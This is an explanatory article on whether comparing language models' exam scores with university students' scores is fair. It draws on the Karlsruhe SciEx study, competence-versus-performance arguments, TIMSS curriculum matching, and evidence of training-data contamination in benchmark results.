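# Fairness of comparing language models with students on university exams

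## How a language model sits a university exam

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to a user. Researchers often test these programs with exams meant for people, such as medical licensing tests, school-leaving exams and end-of-course university exams. They usually report the model's score alongside the students' average. Whether these scores show who is better at the subject depends on how the model and the students arrived at their answers, and the two rarely work under the same conditions.

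*SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov et al., 2024), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, gave seven language models the questions from ten computer science exams from 2022 to 2024. The lecturers marked the models' answers as they would mark a student's. For most questions, they also supplied the average score of the students who had taken the exam. The researchers compared the models' marks with these existing averages, without handling any student's script, and were open about the problem with this comparison.

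### The exam and the prompt

A German university course typically runs for one semester and ends in a written exam, which the lecturer sets and marks. Everyone in the class hears the same lectures and works through the same exercises, and many students also practise on papers from earlier years. Dinh and colleagues describe the whole exam as based on this "centralized course material", which the students studied specifically for that exam. The material covers the course's lectures, notes, exercises and past questions. A lecturer who knows exactly what the class has seen can write questions that depend on it, such as asking for a definition as the lecture gave it or for an algorithm in the lecture's own notation.

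One question in the set opens with "As introduced in the lecture" and concerns Dense Passage Retrieval, a method for finding passages that answer a question. Two encoders (neural networks that turn text into lists of numbers) process the questions and the passages, and the method picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. For two of the five points, the examinee has to explain why training needs irrelevant pairs of question and passage as well as relevant ones. With relevant pairs alone, the encoders could reach a perfect result in training by giving every text the same numbers, which would make them useless for searching. A student would probably remember this from the lecture, while a model could have learned it from the research literature or could work it out from the description in the question.

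The first of those routes exists because of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers break an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. Most of a model's ability to answer questions about databases or neural networks comes from this stage. The collection includes textbooks and papers on these subjects and may include the exam itself, a problem researchers call contamination.

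The Karlsruhe researchers converted each exam into a structured text file and sent the models one question at a time, each with the same short instruction. In it, they told the model that it was a university student and asked it to answer the question and its subquestions, describing in words anything it was supposed to draw. They used a German version of the instruction for German questions. They gave the models no lecture notes, past exams, sample answers or other course material.

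This is a zero-shot test, in which the model gets a question with no worked examples or other preparation for the task. In a few-shot test, the prompt includes a few worked examples before the new question, such as three old exam questions with good answers. Neither test changes the model's internal numbers, so the examples affect its answer only as part of the prompt. Dinh and colleagues used few-shot prompts when they tested models as automatic markers, but not when the models sat the exams.

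Of the 154 questions, 33 involve an image, but four of the seven models could take only text. The researchers sent those four the wording of the question without the image. They also ran two of the larger models, Qwen and Mixtral, in compressed form, storing each of Qwen's internal numbers in about two bits. Compression makes a large model easier to run but usually somewhat less accurate, so the full versions of these two might have scored higher.

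### The marks

The ten exams cover natural language processing, advanced artificial intelligence, deep learning, computer vision, human–computer interaction, databases (two exams, from different years), computer graphics, theoretical computer science and algorithms. Some exams exist in both English and German, so 95 questions are available in English and 97 in German. The lecturers rated 51 questions easy, 71 medium and 32 hard. Formats range from multiple choice to mathematical proofs, which make up most of the theory exam.

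The lecturers marked 1,120 answers in all, using a web page that hid the models' names. Most of them marked questions they had designed themselves. This makes the marking better than in most model evaluations, where the marker is often a hired outsider or another program.

The first two columns of figures below give the results over all ten exams. The last two leave out every question with a picture and every question in German. On the German grade scale 1.0 is the best grade, and anything worse than 4.0 is a fail.

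| Examinee | All exams (%) | German grade | English, text only (%) | German grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4 | 2.4 | 69.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4V | 58.2 | 2.5 | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| Student average | 45.3 | 3.1 | 56.5 | 2.4 |
| Mixtral | 41.1 | 3.5 | 61.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen | 35.4 | 3.7 | 56.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 47.8 | 2.9 |
| Mistral | 25.9 | 4.2 | 48.0 | 3.2 |
| Llava | 21.5 | 4.3 | 42.4 | 3.5 |

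Two of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images), beat the student average over the full set. Claude beat it by 14.1 percentage points. The other five models scored below it, though three of them still passed.

A score of 59.4% is good relative to the class, though Dinh and colleagues are right that it is far from perfect. These exams are hard enough that a student with 45% gets a 3.1, a comfortable pass. The German grades also include a comparison with students, because the lecturers adjust the conversion from points to grades according to how the whole class performed. A model's 2.4 therefore depends partly on how well that year's students did.

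Whether a middling model scores above or below the student average depends a good deal on which questions are included, so it is risky to rely on any single gap. In the right-hand columns, which exclude questions with pictures and questions in German, four models beat the student average instead of two, and Mixtral gains 20 points. Some of that gain must come from dropping questions about images that Mixtral never received. But students could see the pictures, and their average also rises, by 11 points, because they did better on the questions that remain.

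### Which questions were hard, and for whom

Students and several of the weaker models did best on the questions that lecturers called easy and worst on those they called hard. But Claude and GPT-4V scored better on the harder questions, where their lead over the students was also largest.

Dinh and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared scores on individual questions. The Pearson correlation between each model's scores and the students' average scores was between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line and 0 means that they have no such relation. Squaring these correlations shows that the students' averages account for roughly 16% to 36% of the variation in a model's scores. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, because the students' score on each question is an average over a whole class while the model's comes from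 a single marked answer. But noise alone would not make the best models do better on hard questions than on easy ones.

The authors offer two guesses. The first concerns what they call template questions, which return in much the same form every year. Students memorize the procedure from old exams and nearly all get the points, so the lecturer reasonably labels the question easy. A model that has never seen the old exams has to work out from scratch what the lecturer wants. On this account, "easy" means easy for someone who took the course, and part of the model's apparent weakness is a lack of preparation.

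The other guess is that many easy questions involved mathematics, which the models of the time were bad at, while many hard questions called for long written answers, which models produce easily. The lecturers' comments fit this guess fairly well. They noted that some models miscounted the words in a text, had trouble comparing two numbers, or could not follow a simple algorithm. In the theory exam, every model except Claude and GPT-4V failed at the proofs, and those two sometimes went wrong at the same step as students do.

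The template guess has less direct support. To test it, someone would have to mark which questions recur from year to year and see whether the models do worse on those, or give the models past exam papers and see whether the gap closes.

### Conditions the two sides did not share

In their limitations section, Dinh and colleagues give several reasons the comparison could mislead. Unlike the models, the students had studied the course material for the exam. The models worked without time pressure, so they could write longer answers, which the authors believe earned them extra marks. The lecturers also knew they were marking a model's work. Hiding the names concealed which model had written an answer, but student scripts are usually handwritten, and the models' answers tended to be long or to repeat the question, so they would have been hard to disguise as students' answers. The authors also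 note that the set of questions is small.

Of these differences, missing preparation should lower a model's marks, and the lack of time pressure should raise them. The effect of a lecturer recognising a machine's prose is hard to predict, since the lecturer may give credit for a fluent answer that never quite gets to the point or may look for bluff. The Karlsruhe lecturers had some reason to be wary, because they found several answers well written but poor in content, whereas in students' work the two qualities usually go together. The paper does not measure any of these effects, so the 14-point lead could be too large or too small.

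Lacking the context of a course seems to have disadvantaged the models where the lecturer's own framing mattered, but only slightly where the lectures followed published research. According to the lecturers, the models quite easily answered questions in computer graphics, artificial intelligence and deep learning that a student can answer by memorising the lectures. In the computer vision exam, they had little trouble even with very specific questions about particular network designs, perhaps because the original papers were in the training data. In human–computer interaction, however, the models lacked the course context that mattered for many of the theoretical and open-ended questions.

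Another limitation is that the models saw each question on its own, whereas a student sees the whole paper at once and decides where to spend the time. How questions are presented can greatly affect scores. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long problems from science olympiads, the competitions for the strongest school students, giving them each problem either all at once or one part at a time with the earlier parts and answers still in view. Models scored higher with the part-by-part method in all 16 comparisons. The gain was sometimes trivial, but on the international chemistry paper Claude Opus 4.7 went from 31.15 points to 41.68 out of 60.

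Scoring rules can move results even further. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new Chinese high school papers, first counting only final answers and then also penalising faulty reasoning and long responses, measured in tokens. The stricter rules lowered GPT-5's score from 79 to 53 out of 100, a drop nearly twice as large as Claude's lead over the Karlsruhe students. But the 53 shouldn't be treated as the fair score, because examiners don't deduct marks from students for thinking at greater length, and token counts are only loosely comparable to time taken.

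Which of these differences matter depends on the construct, the term in educational testing for the knowledge or skill that an examiner wants to measure. If the examiner uses the retrieval question to test whether someone understands why training needs irrelevant pairs, handwriting speed is not part of the construct, and a student who runs out of time because they write slowly gets a lower score than their understanding deserves. If the lecturer wants to know whether students followed this particular course, the lecture's own wording is part of the construct, and a model that answers correctly from another source has shown something slightly different from what the lecturer wanted to measure.

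### Where models stood by the end of 2026

The Karlsruhe scores are now out of date. Newer models score far above the average student on major entrance exams, and on several they match or beat the best. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 96.9 out of 100 on Japan's common university entrance test in January 2026, when the estimated average for human candidates was 58.1, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*. OpenAI's models had scored 66 in 2024 and 91 in 2025. GPT-5.2 Thinking also scored 503 of 550 points on the University of Tokyo's science exam, where the best successful applicant scored 453, as Kyodo News reported in *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. Teachers from a cram school marked its written answers. In China, the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News ran eight models through the full national entrance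 exam in June and had two experienced teachers mark the written answers blind. Its report, *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (羊城晚报, 2026), says that Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Spark X2 tied on 708 of 750 points, level with the top candidates in Guangdong province. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes an informal newspaper trial in November in which Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions on South Korea's entrance exam, in less than five minutes by its own estimate.

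The weakness in mathematics disappeared quickly. ChatGPT scored 38 of 120 points in the University of Tokyo's mathematics paper for science applicants in 2025 and full marks a year later, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). If easy mathematics questions caused the odd difficulty pattern at Karlsruhe, that pattern should have faded by now. The template guess does not depend on mathematical ability, so it could still be correct.

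Models sometimes lost marks in 2026 because of examiners' expectations rather than the subject itself. In the Chinese test, Spark X2 got 15 of 17 points on the last mathematics problem because it used a symbol from university mathematics, and 羊城晚报 notes that other models risked deductions for correct solutions that went beyond the school syllabus. A student who had spent three years in those schools would know to avoid this. The low history marks in Tokyo are harder to explain. Kyodo News reports that the model that beat every applicant overall scored only 25% on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history.

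All of these are entrance exams, which follow a published national syllabus or something close to it. A course exam like those at Karlsruhe follows one lecturer's choices, and models have recently scored lower on course problems. On *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of science and engineering problems that instructors had tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in February, with 65% of the text-only questions right. GPT-5.2 got 51%, weeks before it topped the Tokyo exam. The researchers capped the models' reasoning at 16,000 tokens per question and marked strictly, so not having the course material is only one possible reason for the lower scores.

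## The case that the comparison is unfair to models

By the day of a course exam, a student has spent months learning what the lecturer tends to ask and what kind of answer the lecturer wants. A model given only the question can lose marks for missing those expectations as well as for getting the subject wrong, and the score doesn't separate the two. People who hold this view therefore treat a low mark in these conditions as weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge of the subject, though they can accept that some low marks do reflect gaps in knowledge.

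### What a course supplies

Some of what students learn in a course is in any textbook on the subject, and a model has probably trained on several of those, but the rest is specific to the course.

Students learn from the syllabus which topics to revise and how to read ambiguous words in exam questions. Only the second puts a model at a disadvantage, since a model doesn't revise. The Karlsruhe exam in advanced artificial intelligence covers language processing, signal processing, speech recognition and cognitive robotics, which is not the range of topics in a standard AI textbook. In this course, "alignment" can mean matching sounds to letters in speech recognition or matching the words of two languages in translation, and students who attended the lectures know which one a question is about.

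Definitions can cause more trouble. Textbooks disagree about whether a finite automaton (a simple abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time) must have a rule for every symbol in every state. A diagram that leaves out the dead ends is incomplete under the stricter definition but correct under the looser one. A lecturer may not repeat the definition in the exam, because the students have used it all semester.

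Students also learn how much to write and what earns the points. In a three-point part of the Karlsruhe question on Dense Passage Retrieval, the examinee has to explain how representing a passage by the numbers attached to a special marker token differs from pooling the numbers of all its words, and what the advantages are. The question doesn't specify how many differences or advantages would earn full marks. A student who has worked through the lecturer's old exams, where similar questions come back year after year, will have a fair idea. Missing the lectures doesn't excuse ignoring explicit instructions, though, and Dinh and colleagues report that some models wrote at length even when the question told them to answer briefly.

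The same researchers' experiment with models as markers offers slight evidence of how far marking habits differ between courses. Without help, GPT-4V's marks on text-only questions correlated at 0.607 with the lecturers' marks. Showing it one marked answer to a different question from the same exam raised the correlation to 0.679, while a marked answer from another course's exam raised it only to 0.616. One possible explanation is that each lecturer has a marking style that a model can pick up from an example. But with two examples, the other course's exam did slightly better than the same exam (0.674 against 0.648), so the difference may be chance.

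How much a model loses by not having taken the course seems to depend on the subject. The Karlsruhe markers noticed the models' lack of course context in human–computer interaction but not in computer vision. The human–computer interaction exam asked students to apply theory in short analyses of a situation. Several theories may fit, and a lecturer will probably look for the ones taught in the course, so a model could write a sensible analysis and still lose marks. The markers didn't count the marks lost this way, so nobody can correct the models' scores by adding a fixed number of points.

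### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what someone or something knows, and performance, which is what they do when tested. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

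Psychologists need this distinction when they study babies, who can't explain themselves. Babies stare for longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know this, but that may be because they have poor control of their hands.

Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, calls for the same care in "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines. Researchers can put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, or give each a different task that tests the same ability. The second is the easiest to apply to exams, and Firestone's example of it comes from image recognition.

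Some image-recognition programs confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects. One called a pattern of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they could not reply "some grey bars". Some researchers took such errors as a sign that the programs see nothing like people do. Zhou and Firestone showed people the same images and made them choose from the programs' labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish". People agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict, so at least some of the strangeness came from limiting the answers to those labels.

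Researchers could easily run an exam version of this experiment. They would give the Karlsruhe papers to good computer science students from another university, with no lecture notes or past papers and the same short instruction that the models received. If these students lost marks on the same human–computer interaction questions as the models, the likely reason would be that both lacked the course material. If the students did well on those questions, the models' lost marks would need another explanation.

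Firestone also warns that people tend to picture humans at their best when they laugh at a machine's mistakes. A student at the end of a semester's revision is close to their best.

Machines can also fail a species-fair test. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The shapes were easy to see, and the networks chose between the same two answers as people, but they did little better than guessing. On one of these problems, people needed about six examples to learn the rule, while the best network hadn't clearly learned it after a million. Those networks are far older than today's models, but their failure is evidence against the suspicion that a defender can always find another excuse. If a machine still fails after researchers have removed the plausible excuses, it probably lacks the ability.

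### Auxiliary factors

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to language models. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success "under fair testing conditions", and they call anything that lowers performance without being part of the tested competence an auxiliary factor. Nervousness, for example, can make a student fail despite knowing the material. For language models, they list extra demands in the task, limits on computation while answering, and interference between processes inside the model.

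The extra demands matter most for exams. Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways to test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. A researcher can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because a model can be sensitive to the rule without being good at answering questions about it.

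On their account, a demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability the researcher wants to measure. Checking the first condition on an exam takes an experiment, such as rewriting a question without the lecturer's private notation and seeing whether the model's mark goes up. The second condition depends on what the exam is meant to measure, so the same notation could be an auxiliary demand in one exam and part of what is being tested in another.

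The closest parallel to the exam problem that Millière and Rathkopf discuss is a dispute about nested sentences. In "The lawyers that the judge near the windows admires are late", the verb "are" must agree with "lawyers", although "judge" and "windows" come between them. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, according to Millière and Rathkopf, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

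This result is strong evidence because a handful of sentences in a prompt can't teach a model English grammar. The ability must already have been there, and the examples mainly showed the model how to use it. The people who beat the unprepared models had also needed orientation.

The parallel with a university course is only partial. The people in the grammar study already knew their language and were trained for an unusual task, while Karlsruhe students spent the semester learning the subject as well as the lecturer's habits. If a researcher gives a model three old exam questions and its marks go up, a defender of the model can fairly claim that it already knew the material. If the researcher gives it the full lecture notes, the model may be copying the answers from them. The argument is strongest for the part of a student's preparation that concerns the exam rather than the subject, and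 nobody has measured how large that part is at Karlsruhe.

People can also disagree about what counts as auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles, in which a model sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse when researchers shuffled it. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about whether counting was part of the ability. Examiners and researchers could easily have the same disagreement about a lecturer's favourite framework in human–computer interaction.

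### Opportunity to learn

Educational testing has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A glossary from the education publisher Corwin defines opportunity to learn as the extent to which students have had a chance to learn the content of the test. There is no single definition, and broader ones include the quality of teaching, the time spent on a topic and the school's resources (Bakan Kalaycioglu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *Intended, Implemented, and Attained Mathematics and Science Curricula at the Eighth Grade*). Opportunity to learn is closely tied to fairness. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), the handbook of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a fair test gives as much information as possible about the construct it measures, regardless of irrelevant features of the person or the setting. If a class never studied fractions, its low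 score on a fractions test reflects the school much more than the children's talent.

TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades, has this problem every time it runs, because no two countries teach exactly the same topics. The organisers therefore check how much the differences matter. *The Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis* (TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center) describes how they did this for the 2019 round. Coordinators in each country marked every question, or item, that belonged to their official curriculum for that grade. An item counted if the curriculum covered it for more than half of the country's students, a rule kept for the 2023 round (TIMSS, 2024). The organisers then used each country's list of items in turn to recalculate every country's average, which showed how each country did on its own curriculum and how the others did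 on it.

Most countries' scores changed very little. In fourth-grade mathematics, most moved by only a point or two. Singapore rose from 625 to 629 on the items its curriculum covered, which is within the margin of error, and Russia had the largest rise, at 16 points. In fourth-grade science, however, Singapore's curriculum covered only 42 of the 169 items, and its average rose by 80 points on those. The scores below are for three of the countries whose curricula covered few of the items, on a scale where the international average was 491.

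| Country | All 169 items | Singapore's 42 items | Korea's 64 items | Japan's 46 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 595 | 675 | 601 | 619 |
| Korea | 588 | 577 | 604 | 595 |
| Japan | 562 | 578 | 578 | 592 |

Singapore led Korea by 7 points on the whole test and by 98 on the items that Singapore taught. On Korea's own list of items, Korea was 3 points ahead, too small a difference to mean much. Even so, the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center concluded that the choice of items had no major effect on how countries compared overall. Items that were hard for one country's students were usually hard for everyone else, so dropping them raised all the averages together. TIMSS also found that countries' relative positions generally varied little in the 1995 third-grade mathematics test, even though the items on the Dutch list carried only 23% of the points and the American list covered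 the entire test.

These results suggest that a mismatch between teaching and test need not badly distort a comparison. Teacher magazine's *TIMSS 2023 insights* adds to this evidence, reporting no strong relationship internationally between the number of topics taught and students' achievement. But the mismatch in TIMSS is limited because its designers build the test around topics that the participating countries report teaching, whereas a lecturer writes an exam for one class. The effect can be large when the overlap is small, as in Singapore's fourth-grade science, where only a quarter of the items matched the curriculum.

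Re-scoring a model in the same way would be awkward, because a model has no official curriculum to check. Bakan Kalaycioglu and colleagues separate the intended curriculum, which the authorities set, from the implemented one, which teachers teach, and the attained one, which students learn. A model's training data is the closest thing it has to an implemented curriculum, and developers rarely publish a full list of that data. A list of topics wouldn't help much, because automata, databases and neural networks all appear in many public texts. Nearly every Karlsruhe question would count as covered, and the scores would barely change.

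A better approach would be to sort questions by whether someone who knows the subject, but not the course, could answer them. Two or three lecturers who teach the same subject elsewhere could go through each paper and mark the questions that depend on the original lectures. Researchers would then recalculate the models' and students' scores on the remaining questions. SciEx includes student averages for 117 of its 154 questions, so much of the necessary data already exists. Dinh and colleagues did something similar when they reported separate results without pictures and German, which some of the models couldn't handle.

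If missing preparation holds models back, removing the course-dependent questions should raise their scores more than the students' scores. It might even lower the students' average, since they had practised those questions. As in TIMSS, a higher score for the model alone would mean little, because the removed questions might be hard for everyone. The shorter exam would also measure something slightly different, because students would no longer get credit for following the course.

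### Coping without preparation

The obvious objection is that people want models to work without preparation. Most users don't attach a semester of lecture notes to their question. They expect the model to work out what they need from a few lines, and if it can't, its knowledge is of limited use to them. On this view, a model that misjudges what a lecturer wants has shown a real weakness and deserves the low mark.

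This is a good reason to report how models do without course material, but not to compare the result with the average of students who had prepared for the exam. A test of whether models or people do better on an unfamiliar exam needs people who are also unfamiliar with it, such as students from another university.

The objection also overlooks that some guessing isn't a skill. Working out from the number of points that a question calls for a short answer takes judgement, and a model that fails to do so deserves to lose marks. But a model that hasn't seen the course material cannot work out which definition of a finite automaton a lecturer in Karlsruhe gave in April. The best it can do is state an assumption and answer on that basis, and a strict lecturer may still deduct a point. Researchers who only count marks put both kinds of loss into the same total.

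Claude 3 Opus beat the Karlsruhe students without seeing any course material, so if preparation were the only difference between them, its lead would understate how well it knew the subject. The five models that scored below the students had the same disadvantage, so they may have known less computer science or only less about the exam.

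## The case that the comparison is unfair to students

Pretraining prepares a language model for exams by training it on textbooks, lecture notes and solved exercises from many universities, far more than any student could read. So although the Karlsruhe models received only the exam questions, people who consider the comparison unfair to students say it is wrong to claim that only the students prepared. They think a model's lead over the student average probably makes the model look better than it is.

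### What a model has already read

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) make this argument in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*. They gave ChatGPT the second-year algorithms exam at their own university, Tübingen, and it narrowly passed. The exam covers topics such as sorting, ways of visiting every point in a network, and dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Universities around the world teach these topics in much the same way, Wikipedia covers them fairly well, and homework problems with solutions are available online. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore assume that ChatGPT's training data included many similar exercises, and they do not conclude from the pass that it understood any computer science.

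The exam material is standard. In one exercise, for example, students had to prove that √n grows more slowly than n^(2/3). A short proof is to divide the first by the second, which gives n^(−1/6), and this shrinks towards zero as n grows. ChatGPT's proof was flawless. A second-year student has probably done a handful of similar exercises, while the web must hold hundreds.

The rest of the results support the argument less well. ChatGPT gave a very good answer on dynamic programming, which the students found hard. But it did badly on exercises that required working through a standard algorithm and drawing the result, which were among the easiest for the students. One of these required a graph without loops, and ChatGPT drew one with many. Plenty of web pages explain those algorithms. In early 2023, at least, having the explanation in the training data didn't guarantee that a model could carry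 out the procedure.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, mention that Meta trained some versions of its Llama 4 model on 30 trillion tokens. Someone who read eight hours a day for fifty years would get through roughly two billion words, so the training text amounts to on the order of ten thousand lifetimes of reading. Most of that text has nothing to do with any particular exam.

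A model's developers choose what it trains on, and their choice can work like revision. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers took practice questions from ten standard tests, ranked web documents by how closely they resembled those questions, and trained models on the top tenth. These models needed only about a fifth of the computation to match the average scores of models trained on unfiltered text. The benefit depended heavily on which test the training text resembled. A model trained on text resembling a trivia quiz scored 48.8% on that quiz, while one trained on text resembling a test of everyday common sense scored 15.6% on the same quiz.

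Leaked answers don't seem to explain the gain. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, and removing text that overlapped with the test questions changed the average score by 0.2 points. The overlap check would have missed reworded copies, but most of the gain probably came from reading relevant material, much as it does for a student.

### Knowledge, practice and the question itself

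When people say that a model came prepared, they may mean that it knows the subject, has practised the type of question, or has seen the question itself. Students learn the subject and practise on old papers, and their lecturers encourage this, but seeing the actual paper beforehand is cheating. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that someone who looks at the paper the night before faces disqualification, whatever their score.

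A model whose training data includes the exam and its answers has had the same advantage, even if nobody intended it. This could easily happen with published exams. Larsen (2023), in *Creating Large Language Model Resistant Exams*, notes that the web has many exam questions and similar ones, often with the correct answer alongside.

Practice and cheating are harder to separate when lecturers reuse questions. If Dinh and colleagues are right about the template questions at Karlsruhe, some students had already solved them with different numbers, and nobody calls that cheating. It would be inconsistent to call it cheating when a model trains on a reworded version of an exam question, unless someone put that version in the training data on purpose.

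The complaint on the students' behalf is that a model may have trained on papers and worked solutions from hundreds of lecturers, while a student may have only a few old papers by one lecturer. This gives the model a large advantage on a standard question about sorting, but the student's papers are more useful for a question about a framework that only that lecturer uses.

### One sheet of notes

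The students at Tübingen could bring a single A4 sheet, handwritten on one side. The exam's cover page included a declaration that they would use nothing else. The paper that Bordt and von Luxburg handed in for ChatGPT, under the name Chatama Gopelte, carried the same declaration.

A student has to decide what to put on the notes sheet and remember everything else. Someone who forgets how a particular sorting method works, and didn't write it down, loses the marks. A model without a search tool can't look anything up either, but it retains a vast amount from training.

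A language model doesn't retain a perfect copy of its training text. The largest models in the experiment on matching pretraining data to tests had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 200 tokens per parameter, which is too much text to store word for word. Such models are more likely to retain what many pages repeat, such as a well-known algorithm, than a remark that appears in one set of lecture notes.

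AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) describes an example of this sort of memory in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When given the title of a problem from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, GPT-4 linked to the exact contest in which the problem had appeared, even though it had no internet access. It also gave the number of the contest round, but was off by one. A student would be unlikely to remember such a detail, and someone looking it up would probably have got the number right.

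Universities don't disqualify students for having an excellent memory, so a model's ability to retain a lot isn't unfair in itself. But a closed-book exam deliberately makes students work from memory, which disadvantages them far more than it does a model. If recall is part of what the exam is meant to measure, the model's marks are fair. If the lecturer bans books only to stop students copying, it would be fairer to compare the model with students who can use a textbook.

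### Testing for contamination

The most direct way to find out whether a model was trained on an exam is to search its training data. Outside researchers can rarely do that, so they look for indirect signs.

One way to check whether a model has already seen a test item is to show it half of the item and see whether it can supply the rest. *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes this check on GPT-4 with statements about clinical trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.033 for reproducing text from the missing half exactly and 0.322 on a looser measure that gives credit for matching words in sequence. The researchers took the low exact score to suggest that GPT-4 may not have seen the items, and thought the looser matches might come from its ability to guess likely keywords.

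Another method is to name the test in the prompt. If a model then does better, it may be connecting the questions with something in its training data. *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding* (2024) reports trying this on two sets of questions about scanned documents and infographics, with the wrong name as a control. The evidence was inconclusive, but it suggested that both sets might have been in the training data of the text-only versions of GPT-4.

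Neither method can rule out that a model learned from a text, because it can do so without being able to recite the text or connect it with a name. Dates are often more informative. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) tested three OpenAI models on exams for medical specialists that went online in April 2023. Two of the models had training data only up to September 2021, so they couldn't have learned from the published exams. The third had data up to December 2023. The researchers still thought it unlikely that this model had learned the answers, because the answer keys were in separate files inside zip archives and listed only question numbers and letters. But they noted that doctors could have discussed the questions online, perhaps even before the exams were officially published.

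### OpenAI's claims about GPT-4

The best-known dispute about preparation began with GPT-4. OpenAI reported results on many professional and academic exams in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and wrote that it "did no specific training for these exams". It credited the model's exam ability mainly to pretraining. Later training on human feedback made no difference on average to the multiple-choice scores.

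If the model's ability came from pretraining, then pretraining was its preparation for the exams, which supports the students' side. OpenAI also gave the model some help that resembles exam practice. For the multiple-choice sections, its prompts included questions from a similar exam with correct answers and explanations. For most exams, the researchers refined their method on one exam paper and used a different one for the final score. OpenAI also disclosed that the pretraining data included some of the official practice problems for GSM8K, a separate test of school mathematics.

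OpenAI checked for contamination by removing spaces and symbols from each exam question, picking three stretches of 50 characters at random, and searching the training data for an exact match. By this measure, 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, were contaminated, but none of those on the bar exam were. The company then scored each exam again without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two results.

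Narayanan and Kapoor called the check superficial. Fifty characters without spaces is only about ten words, so changing the names and numbers in a copied problem could easily defeat the search. They also had evidence that GPT-4 sometimes relied on memory. Horace He had noticed that it solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Its training data ended in September 2021, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September of that year but none from after 12 September.

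Easy problems are unlikely to have become so much harder within a week, so memorisation is the best explanation. Memorisation didn't inflate OpenAI's published Codeforces rating, which was based on recent contests and was very low. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't run the same comparison for most of the other exams because they had no clean way to separate the questions by date. The comparison shows that GPT-4 could recall answers, but not how many of its exam marks came from recall.

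### Reworded questions

Three years later, Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much a check like OpenAI's misses. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched a sample of that data for "semantic duplicates", items that require the same solution as a test question but are worded differently. Another language model judged the likely matches, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

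Researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from Codeforces. OpenAI's 50-character search would have removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the standard methods together caught only 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of about half the questions in a logic puzzle test that the Olmo team had used to report its results. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

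Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether such duplicates affect scores. They split the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into halves. They trained three small models on general material that included reworded versions of one half, at about the rate they had estimated for real training data. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half, whose questions they had never seen in any form, than models trained only on clean material.

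For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, reworded versions barely helped and sometimes did harm. But the MuSR result held in all three models, and it looks very much like the improvement students get from practising on last year's exam questions. Students choose to practise, though, while a model's developers may not know that its training included similar questions.

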